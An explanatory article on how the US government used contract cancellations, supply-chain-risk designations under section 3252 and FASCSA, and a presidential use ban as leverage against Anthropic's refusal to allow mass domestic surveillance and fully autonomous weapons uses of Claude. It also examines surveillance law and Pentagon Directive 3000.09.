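# How the US government uses contracts and use bans as leverage over AI developers' safety terms

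## What do AI developers sell to the US government, and who sets the terms?

The US government buys AI from the same companies that sell it to the public. It is mainly interested in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Civil servants use them to draft documents and write software. The armed forces also use them to analyse intelligence and plan operations.

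Developers usually attach safety terms to these sales. These terms are contract clauses, usage policies or technical limits that restrict what a customer may do with a model. In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) insisted on "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted the company.

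Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, gave Anthropic the ultimatum. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, is the Pentagon's technology chief. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic and runs it, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Howard Lutnick and Susie Wiles matter later in the year. Lutnick is the Secretary of Commerce, whose department administers export controls on technology, and Wiles is President Donald Trump's chief of staff.

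### How agencies get a model

The best-known purchases are direct ones. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supports AI projects across the armed services. On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's had been public since June. The news site The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also sold advice, agreeing to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join its tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their own next models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and give them data for testing.

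A model can also reach an agency inside another firm's product. Claude ran inside Maven Smart System, a platform that the data-analysis company Palantir sells to the military and that commanders use for intelligence work and targeting. Amazon Web Services hosts Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Palantir's FedStart programme lets developers run their applications on infrastructure that already has the government's security approval. Google's cloud supplied some of that infrastructure for Claude, according to Business Wire's *Anthropic Joins Palantir’s FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application*.

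A third way for developers to sell to the government is through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government. In August, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. Days later, GSA (2025) announced a similar offer of Claude to all three branches of government, with up to a year's access for $1. The developers presumably accepted such a low price to establish themselves as government suppliers.

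The procurement route an agency takes strongly affects whose terms apply. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explained the differences in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). She wrote that contractors restrict government use all the time, though much of the public argument treated such restrictions as new.

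| Route | Example | Terms the parties start from |
|---|---|---|
| "Other transaction" agreement, for research and prototypes | The 2025 Pentagon awards | None; the two sides negotiate everything |
| Ordinary commercial purchase | An agency buys licences for an AI product already on the market | The developer's standard terms, usage policy included |
| Upgrade to existing software | Microsoft Copilot | The existing agreement with the software firm |
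| Order through GSA | The $1 offers | Whatever GSA negotiated; the ordering agency can change little |
| Negotiated procurement | A tailored contract | Terms the agency bargains for, at the cost of time and paperwork |
| Model inside another firm's product | Claude in Maven | One agreement between government and seller, another between seller and developer |

The 2025 awards were other transaction agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. This gave both sides unusual freedom to negotiate terms. The Pentagon could ask for unrestricted use and a developer could ask for prohibitions, but they had no standard clause to fall back on if they disagreed.

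### Why a ceiling is not revenue

The Pentagon may spend up to $200 million under each of these agreements, which news reports often call "$200 million contracts". It has legally committed to pay, or "obligated", far less. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) put the value of OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000 and the sum obligated at signing at $1,999,998, or one per cent. Anthropic's agreement had the same two figures, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, an entry in a database of federal contracts.

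By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had still obligated only about $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million award and had pushed the possible end date back a year, to June 2027, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*. This weakens the contrast that Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) drew between the award and the many Pentagon technology deals with a huge advertised total, spread over years, of which only a small part is guaranteed. Actual spending may be higher than the public entries suggest, because later amendments added work that the government has redacted.

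Even the full ceiling would be small for companies of this size. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, an annual estimate based on current sales, reached $14 billion by February 2026 and passed $30 billion in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Spread over the agreement's two years, $200 million would have been less than one per cent of the February figure. When the Pentagon cancelled the deal, Fortune (2026) called the loss "not a huge blow" and said the larger danger was that other businesses might have to drop Claude too.

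The developers still had reasons to want the work. OpenAI used its award to launch a government sales initiative, apparently hoping for more contracts. The Pentagon is also the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, and its requirements for suppliers can become de facto rules well beyond the military (Axios, *AI policy's new power center*, 2026).

### What a classified network is, and how Claude got there first

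A classified network is a government computer system for secret material, and only specially authorised products may run on it. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified work, and Level 6 covers information up to "secret". Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so an analyst using one cannot open a chatbot's website. Someone has to install the model on approved servers inside the network and get it through security review, and the people who maintain it need clearances.

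A developer must spend time and money on all this before it earns anything. Even for unclassified military work, ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it in August 2026 (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A developer that starts late therefore cannot catch up in a few weeks, however good its model is.

Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, in June 2024. Later that year it partnered with Palantir, whose software the military already used, and Amazon, which had the approved servers, to use their existing access. By the time of the 2025 award, Anthropic could already describe Claude as part of "mission workflows on classified networks".

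This made Claude important to the Pentagon for reasons that had little to do with the $200 million agreement. In February 2026 a Pentagon official who was otherwise scathing about Anthropic conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Michael came close to saying the same in September, when he told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called that a mistake regardless of which company made the model. He had nearly fixed the problem by then, with about 90 per cent of the classified work moved to other developers' models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

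The replacements came through agreements the Pentagon announced on 1 May 2026. DW listed seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Warren (2026) counted eight and complained that the Pentagon had given "virtually no details" of the contracts.

### Where a safety term can sit

A developer that does not want its model used to track Americans in bulk can put that limit in the contract, in its usage policy, or in the model and the way it is deployed. Who can undo the limit depends on where the developer puts it.

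A contract clause binds both sides, and in principle neither can rewrite it alone. But Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under ordinary federal contracts the government can direct changes or end the deal for its own convenience, while a contractor who objects must usually keep working and claim money afterwards. Other transaction agreements lack that default disputes procedure, so the developer has only the remedies it negotiated. Under either type of agreement, a clause mostly helps the developer after a breach has happened. If the model is part of Palantir's product, the clause the developer cares about may be in its commercial agreement with Palantir, to which the Pentagon is not a party.

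A usage policy is the developer's published list of things customers may not do. The developer can tighten or loosen it without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google gave up a similar pledge on weapons and surveillance a year later. When OpenAI won its Pentagon award, it stated that every use had to be consistent with its policies, and one of its officials told Breaking Defense that these policies prohibited the development or use of weapons. The Pentagon's notice listed "warfighting" as one of the award's two purposes. A usage policy binds the government only if the contract includes it. An ordinary commercial purchase includes it by default, but in an other transaction agreement the developer has to negotiate to include it.

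Developers can also set limits in the technology itself. They can train models to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs and block some of them), and decide where a model runs. Unlike a contract clause, these controls can stop a use before it happens. Altman told his staff in February 2026 that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a layered system of such controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has since said that its Pentagon deployment is cloud-only and that it can update the classifiers as it sees fit.

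The strength of a technical safeguard depends on who controls the running system. Anthropic's position on the classified networks was quite different from the one OpenAI describes. Parameter reported that, during the litigation over the blacklisting, an Anthropic representative told the court the company had no technical means to remotely switch off a deployed model, alter it, or monitor what the military did with it. Any refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude remained in the deployed model, but the company could no longer strengthen them or check whether they worked.

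The Pentagon has also taken an interest in this layer. The Intercept obtained papers that included a version of OpenAI's contract calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the language, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed the document as the executed contract, then told the reporters hours later to disregard that. OpenAI may well be right about the final text, but the draft is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, since OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the Pentagon.

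The layers can also conflict, for example when a contract permits all lawful uses but the developer's classifier blocks one. Tillipman asks which would prevail under OpenAI's agreement but cannot answer, because the clause that would settle it is not public.

### Leverage and outside options

In a negotiation, each side's outside option is what it is left with if the talks fail. Suppose a café buys its bread from one bakery, which forbids customers to resell day-old loaves, and the café owner wants that condition removed. If they cannot agree, the café will have to buy from the next-best bakery in town, and the baker will have to find another buyer for the loaves. Either side can hold out more easily if its outside option is good, as when the café has three good bakeries on its street or the baker has a queue out of the door.

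Leverage is the power to get better terms by being able to make the other side worse off if there is no agreement. The café owner has some because he can stop buying. He has much more if he also decides who gets a stall at the town market.

In most disputes over usage restrictions, the only leverage either side uses is the threat to walk away from the deal. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observed that such restrictions are extremely common and that a buyer who dislikes one can look for a different contract. Anthropic could afford to lose the deal in February 2026, because the Pentagon provided a very small share of its revenue, while the Pentagon had no substitute ready on its classified networks. But the government could also threaten Anthropic's business with other customers, and the strength of that threat depended on what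 the law let officials do to a supplier after a dispute.

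## Which powers let the government drop a developer or shut it out?

An agency can stop buying a developer's model for almost any reason. Officials need more specific legal authority to keep the developer out of other agencies, or out of the products that contractors sell to the military. The main powers are below, roughly from mildest to harshest. FASCSA stands for the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

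| Power | Who decides | What they must find | Notice to the company | Whom it binds | Where the company can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a contract lapse | The buying agency | Nothing | The end date in the contract | That agency | Usually nowhere |
| Termination for convenience | The agency's contracting officer | That ending the contract serves the government's interest | Written notice | That agency, for that contract | Board of contract appeals or Court of Federal Claims |
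| Removal from purchasing schedules | GSA | Whatever the schedule contract requires | Usually written notice | Agencies that order through GSA | As for termination |
| Presidential order | The President | Nothing specific | None required | Federal agencies | District court, against the agencies |
| Suspension or debarment | An agency's debarring official | Misconduct, or another serious doubt about the supplier | Notice and a chance to reply | All agencies, and many subcontracts | District court |
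| Section 3252 | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | A supply chain risk that milder measures would not reduce | No hearing required | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | District court, with limits if the reasons are secret |
| FASCSA exclusion by one agency | The agency's head | The same, under a broader definition | 30 days to reply, which the head can postpone | That agency and its contractors, for information technology | D.C. Circuit only |
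| FASCSA order for many agencies | The homeland security, defense or intelligence chief | The same, after a council's recommendation | 30 days to reply | The agencies under that chief | D.C. Circuit only |
| Defense Production Act | The President or his delegates | That the order would promote national defence | The order itself | The developer, which must supply | District court |

### Ending a purchase

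The simplest option is to let a contract run out. The government may generally choose its suppliers, and Judge Rita Lin accepted this even though she ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If an agency holds a new competition, a developer that loses can bring a bid protest, a legal challenge to how the agency made the award. The court can block the award, but under the U.S. Code (2010) the only money it can grant is the cost of preparing the bid.

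An agency can terminate a contract for convenience, which means it does not have to show that the supplier did anything wrong. This right grew out of the government's need to stop buying munitions when a war ended, and it is now standard in federal contracts. The agency pays for work already done and the reasonable costs of winding down, but not for the profit the supplier expected from the remaining work. The supplier can dispute the amount before a board of contract appeals or in the Court of Federal Claims. Judges rarely overturn the termination itself, because the supplier would have to show bad faith or an abuse of discretion.

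Anthropic's 2025 award was an other transaction agreement, so the right to cancel it depended on the agreement's terms. Cancelling was probably cheap for the Pentagon because it had obligated little of the money.

GSA can make a developer's products harder to buy without cancelling any other agency's contract. On 27 February 2026 it announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi.gov, a site where agencies can try out AI models, and from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that GSA has already negotiated and other agencies can order from. The law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* connects both removals to the President's order of that day. An agency could in principle still buy a removed product through its own contract, but it would have to do the negotiating and paperwork itself.

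### Orders that cover every agency

Congress has not set a procedure for a presidential use ban. President Trump issued one on social media, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He did not cite a statute, make a formal finding or give the company a chance to reply.

The legal basis for such an order is the President's general authority over the executive branch. Anthropic argued that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed this one, the only claim on which Judge Lin ruled against the company outright. She found only that Anthropic had failed to show that the President had clearly exceeded his powers, and she ruled that agencies had violated the company's constitutional rights by carrying out the order. A company in this position sues the agencies rather than the President.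 Similarly, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 by ruling against his Secretary of Commerce.

Debarment is the ordinary way to exclude an untrustworthy supplier from contracts across the government. The grounds listed in the Federal Acquisition Regulation include fraud, bribery, serious failure to perform a contract, and any other cause that casts grave doubt on a supplier's responsibility. The agency tells the company why it proposes to debar it, the company has 30 days to respond, and an official holds a hearing if the two sides dispute important facts. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years. An agency can also suspend a company temporarily, usually while it investigates. Suspension takes effect immediately, and the company argues its case afterwards. Under the rules, officials should use either measure only to protect the government,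 not to punish the supplier.

Debarment also bars contractors from giving the debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, according to the regulation that Judge Lin quotes. The rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a standard Claude licence may well count as one. Venable noted in the first days of the dispute that the administration did not appear to be using debarment. It would have been a poor fit, since Anthropic had committed no fraud and its government customers were happy with Claude's performance.

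### What counts as a supply chain risk

The government can designate a supplier a supply chain risk without any misconduct by the supplier. Congress created this power in a defence act passed in 2010, when it feared that a globalised technology industry had exposed military networks to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The current law, section 3252 of the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, lets the Secretary of Defense, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, which include systems for intelligence work, commanding forces and controlling weapons. The secretary can also direct a contractor working on such a system to exclude the supplier. The section doesn't cover other agencies, or a contractor's dealings with the supplier in unrelated work.

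Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The secretary must also give committees in Congress an explanation that includes the milder measures considered. The section gives the company no right to be heard. Judge Lin presumed this was because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees. The secretary can also keep the reasons secret, in which case the company cannot bring a bid protest.

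Until December 2024, the statute required the secretary to get a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Congress dropped that requirement, but the Pentagon's own regulations still include it. In Anthropic's case, the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with the company.

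Under section 3252, a supply chain risk exists when "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The adversary's aim must be to spy on the system or to deny, disrupt or degrade its use. Officials have to show only that there is a risk of this, not that anyone has done it.

Congress did not define "adversary". The word could mean an enemy state, or merely the other side in a lawsuit. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for an earlier version of the law took the narrower view, describing the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". That wording can still cover Americans. A domestic supplier that planted malicious code in a military system would presumably qualify.

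The word "sabotage" makes the definition harder to apply to a contract dispute. Suppose a supplier sells the Pentagon a mapping program and says openly that the program will not plot routes for armed drones. A rival sells a program with no stated limits but secretly adds code that will make the map fail on a chosen day. The Pentagon loses something it wants in both cases, but only the rival has committed sabotage. The open supplier has offered a limited product, and the Pentagon can decide whether to buy it.

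Michael argued in his memorandum supporting the designation that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" through unreasonably restrictive terms, and that this met the definition. Judge Lin disagreed, reading section 3252 as directed at "covert acts or hacks" and not at a company's public position on its contract.

### Why FASCSA reaches further

The government also relied on FASCSA, which is worded more broadly than section 3252. Section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code lets every agency head, including the Secretary of Defense, exclude suppliers of information technology. This power covers products with embedded software and all types of cloud services, whether or not they belong to a national security system. The definition of supply chain risk uses "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" where section 3252 uses "an adversary" and "otherwise subvert".

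These small changes mattered in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where two of three judges at the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under FASCSA. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow, which made a company's motives irrelevant. On that reading, the openly limited mapping program could also be a supply chain risk, because its maker built it not to do something the Pentagon wants.

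Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors", and that the majority had turned a contractor's willingness to enforce its own restrictions into a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes much the same complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The objection is strong because verbs like "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" suggest bad intent in the rest of the list. But Congress chose "any person" after using "adversary" in the older law, which gives the majority's broader reading some support.

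FASCSA also provides for orders that cover many agencies at once. Under 41 U.S.C. § 1323, an interagency council recommends that the government exclude a supplier or remove its products. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. If their orders together cover the whole government, GSA must take the supplier off its purchasing schedules.

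Hegseth used the single-agency power against Anthropic instead of this route. His action bound the Pentagon and its contractors, while civilian agencies dropped Claude because the President told them to. The administration therefore got something like a government-wide exclusion without the council's recommendation or the 30 days Anthropic would have had to answer it.

A company can challenge a FASCSA exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, and must file within 60 days of notice. Section 1327 of title 41 of the U.S. Code allows the usual grounds, such as arbitrary reasoning, lack of evidence or a breach of the Constitution. The government can show the judges classified evidence that the company never sees. District courts cannot hear these claims, so a company that the Pentagon excludes under both FASCSA and section 3252 must win in two courts. Anthropic filed in both on 9 March 2026, and won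 on section 3252 but lost on FASCSA. In October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which still listed the case as open in mid-November.

### How officials can act before hearing the company

In an ordinary FASCSA case, the agency's acquisition and information chiefs recommend an exclusion, and the agency sends the company a notice explaining why. The company has 30 days to send evidence and arguments, which the agency head must consider before deciding. The notice must stay confidential until the decision, which gives the company a chance to rebut the accusation before its customers hear of it.

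Subsection (c) of section 4713 lets the agency head decide to exclude a company before notifying it if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The agency head then has 60 days to exclude the company. The company gets notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after the agency has dealt with the urgent problem. The agency head must promptly consider any response and change the decision where appropriate. Congress must receive notice within seven days of the exclusion.

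The urgent route postpones the company's hearing. The delay can cause much of the damage, because customers may leave before the company has answered. The U.S. Code does not define an urgent interest or set a deadline for the later hearing. Anthropic learned of its exclusion on 4 March 2026, when it was already in force. The company did not receive the written determination until 19 March, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

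Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to supply it. This weakens the case for urgency, although the Pentagon could reply that it needed time to replace a model already in use on its classified networks.

### Forcing a developer to supply

The Defense Production Act lets the government force a company to supply it, rather than drop the company or shut it out. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get scarce goods ahead of other customers. The President, or an official he delegates the power to, can require a company to accept an order and fill it first if this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime.

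When Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026, he warned that the Pentagon might use the act to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions. In *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) wrote that the act could "theoretically" have allowed this, and they regarded the later designation as a step back from that threat.

Their caution seems right. The act clearly lets the government buy a company's existing products ahead of other customers, but it is less clear that the government can also change the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's rules allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have been even harder to defend, because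 the Pentagon would have been demanding a product that did not yet exist.

A designated developer can still walk away from the Pentagon, though it loses more by doing so. A valid order to supply under the act would remove that option. The two threats also rest on nearly opposite claims, since the act treats the product as essential to national security and a designation treats it as a danger. Judge Lin took the combination as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

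### Earlier bans, and a threat that ends with a signature

Until 2026 the best-known bans of this kind fell on foreign companies. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company. Officials feared that the Russian government could exploit the software's deep access to the computers it protected. Congress soon extended the ban to the whole government in the annual defense authorization act for 2018. Kaspersky offered to let outsiders inspect its source code and moved some of its data processing to Switzerland, but the ban remained. Kaspersky also sued, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in 2018, holding that Congress had acted to protect government networks, not to punish the company.

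Congress went further against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Section 889 of the act for 2019 bars agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei and several other Chinese firms. Its Part B also bars them from contracting with companies that use such equipment as an important part of their own systems, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the government. As Venable observed, Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic resembled Part B. But Congress had expressly authorised the Huawei ban, and the government later conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's.

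The defense authorization act for 2026 applied the same approach to AI models. It directed the Pentagon to keep its systems free of AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek or by other companies tied to China or a few other hostile states. The act allows waivers for purposes such as research.

Anthropic's designation took effect immediately, but Congress has sometimes given buyers years to adjust. In December 2022, it passed a ban on certain Chinese-made semiconductors that takes effect only after five years and lets agencies keep equipment they already have.

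Mortlock and colleagues say that the Pentagon had previously used section 3252 against Kaspersky and Huawei. But the public bans on those companies rest on other laws, and earlier uses of section 3252 are hard to check because it permits secrecy. According to Quartz, Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label.

Kaspersky, Huawei and DeepSeek could not escape their bans by agreeing to a contract term, because Congress objected to the governments that might control them. A permanent ban of this sort may well improve security, but it gives officials no leverage over the supplier's terms, since the supplier gains nothing by conceding.

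Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. The Pentagon kept negotiating after he carried out the threat. On 4 March, a day after the date on the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close".

The offer is hard to explain if the Pentagon feared sabotage, because a company willing to poison its model could do so just as easily after signing a new contract. It makes more sense under the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA. If the danger is that Claude's restrictions will block a military operation, Anthropic can remove the danger by removing the restrictions. In FASCSA's procedure for wider orders, the council may likewise tell a supplier what it could change to have a recommendation withdrawn. The broad definition therefore makes exclusion much more useful as a bargaining tool, because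 officials can treat a safety term as a risk that the developer can eliminate by dropping the term.

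## What would "all lawful uses" permit that Anthropic wanted to forbid?

The Pentagon and Anthropic agreed about nearly everything the military did with Claude. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic supported all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

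The two sides disagreed about what should rule these uses out. Under "all lawful uses", the only limits are the law and the government's own policies. Anthropic wanted its exceptions to apply even where law and policy allowed the use.

| Use of the model | Allowed under "all lawful uses"? | Allowed with the two exceptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Reading one suspected spy's messages under a court order | Yes | Yes |
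| Profiling a whole city from purchased records | Largely yes | No |
| Guiding a missile to a target that a person chose | Yes | Yes |
| Letting a drone choose and attack targets with no human involved | Yes, if it passes the Pentagon's own review | No |

The term also affects who decides doubtful cases. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to allow any uses that the Pentagon "deemed lawful", in the words of First Amendment Watch, so the Pentagon's own lawyers would judge first. His department had already made this general policy in a January 2026 memorandum, which gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*.

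### What agencies may do with data they buy

US law protects Americans fairly well against targeted surveillance. To wiretap someone, an agency needs permission from an ordinary court in a criminal case, or from a special intelligence court if it suspects spying. The rules on bulk data are weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post by anonymous authors who consulted a national security lawyer, roughly summarizes them. Agencies may not set out to collect Americans' communications in bulk, but they may keep what they pick up "incidentally" while surveilling foreigners and later search it for a particular American.

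The rules are even looser for data an agency buys. Data brokers sell businesses and governments records they collect from apps, advertisers and shops. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

According to the blog, agencies can do whatever they want with purchased data, apart from some phone location records that the Supreme Court protected in 2018. The law may permit even more than that. The 2018 case, *Carpenter v. United States*, was about police who made phone companies hand over a customer's location history, and the court did not rule on purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to use location data it had bought. But the blog may also overstate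 agencies' freedom, because intelligence agencies have internal rules on how they handle information about Americans. The executive branch writes those rules and can change them.

Suppose an agency buys three sets of records covering everyone in a city of a million people:

- **Location.** A weather app has recorded where each phone goes, under an advertising number instead of a name. One phone spends its nights at a house on Elm Street and its weekdays at a hospital.
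- **Browsing.** The same advertising number appears in a log of website visits. Its owner has been reading an immigration lawyer's pages about deportation.
- **Purchases.** A shop's loyalty scheme has a woman's name and the Elm Street address. She recently bought poster board and paint, and the following Saturday the phone was at a protest outside city hall.

None of these facts reveals much alone. A model that combines them could infer that the woman probably works at the hospital, goes to protests and may have a relative at risk of deportation. It could also be wrong, for instance if she lent her phone to her sister.

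A human analyst could do the same work, but perhaps for only one person a day. Covering the whole city would then take a million working days, or about a year for 4,000 analysts. No agency would spend that much on people it had no reason to suspect, so the expense protected them where the law did not. Many copies of a model can work at once, so the same job might take days and cost little more than the computing time.

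Ordinary software could already match records by address and search messages for a name, but a dissident could avoid a keyword search by leaving out the keyword. A language model can often work out what a message is about even without the keyword. The blog post describes a hypothetical agency that gives every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, and argues that current law would allow it.

Under "all lawful uses", Claude could profile the whole city as long as the agency's lawyers approved. Anthropic's exception would forbid this but still allow Claude to help investigate one suspected foreign agent. Some cases would be borderline, such as profiling the 500 people who attended a particular protest. A contract would need to define "mass", or at least specify who decides what counts.

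Parnell's assurance that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance is less reassuring than it seems, because officials have used such words narrowly. According to the blog, the government uses the term for mass searches of its databases, but not for building them. In 2013 the Director of National Intelligence denied under oath that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, collected data on millions of Americans, although the agency was gathering their phone records in bulk at the time.

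The administration's lawyers can also interpret "lawful" broadly. President George W. Bush's lawyers decided that his constitutional powers allowed him to collect phone and internet records in bulk without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme, and Congress did not end bulk collection of phone records until 2015.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026) tells national security agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This does not restrict the analysis of purchased data if the purchase and the analysis are already lawful. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

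### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as when a pilot fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft.

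The directive's category is broader than Anthropic's exception because it includes weapons that choose their own targets while an operator watches and can stop them. Amodei objected only to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy.

Under the directive, engineers must design every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for more instructions. Lawyers must check that it complies with the law of war.

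Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military can use them. Emil Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who must approve development. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need".

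A weapon that passes these checks is allowed to choose its own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, said the same when the revision came out, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

What the directive allows depends largely on the word "appropriate", which it does not define. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the directive. The government has called the word "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon and can mean a broader decision about how, when, where and why to use it. A commander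 who sends armed drones over a stretch of sea for an hour and lets them pick out enemy boats might well satisfy the rule.

Pentagon officials have sometimes described the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require this. A colonel working on defences against drones had made a similar claim in 2021, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". If these officials were right, "all lawful uses" would already exclude the weapons that worried Anthropic.

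The directive also does not apply to cyber weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA or the police either.

### Law at signing and law as later changed

The Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it without Congress's approval, though it must tell Congress about any change within 30 days and must also report waivers. In his June memorandum, Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without any public announcement of a new version.

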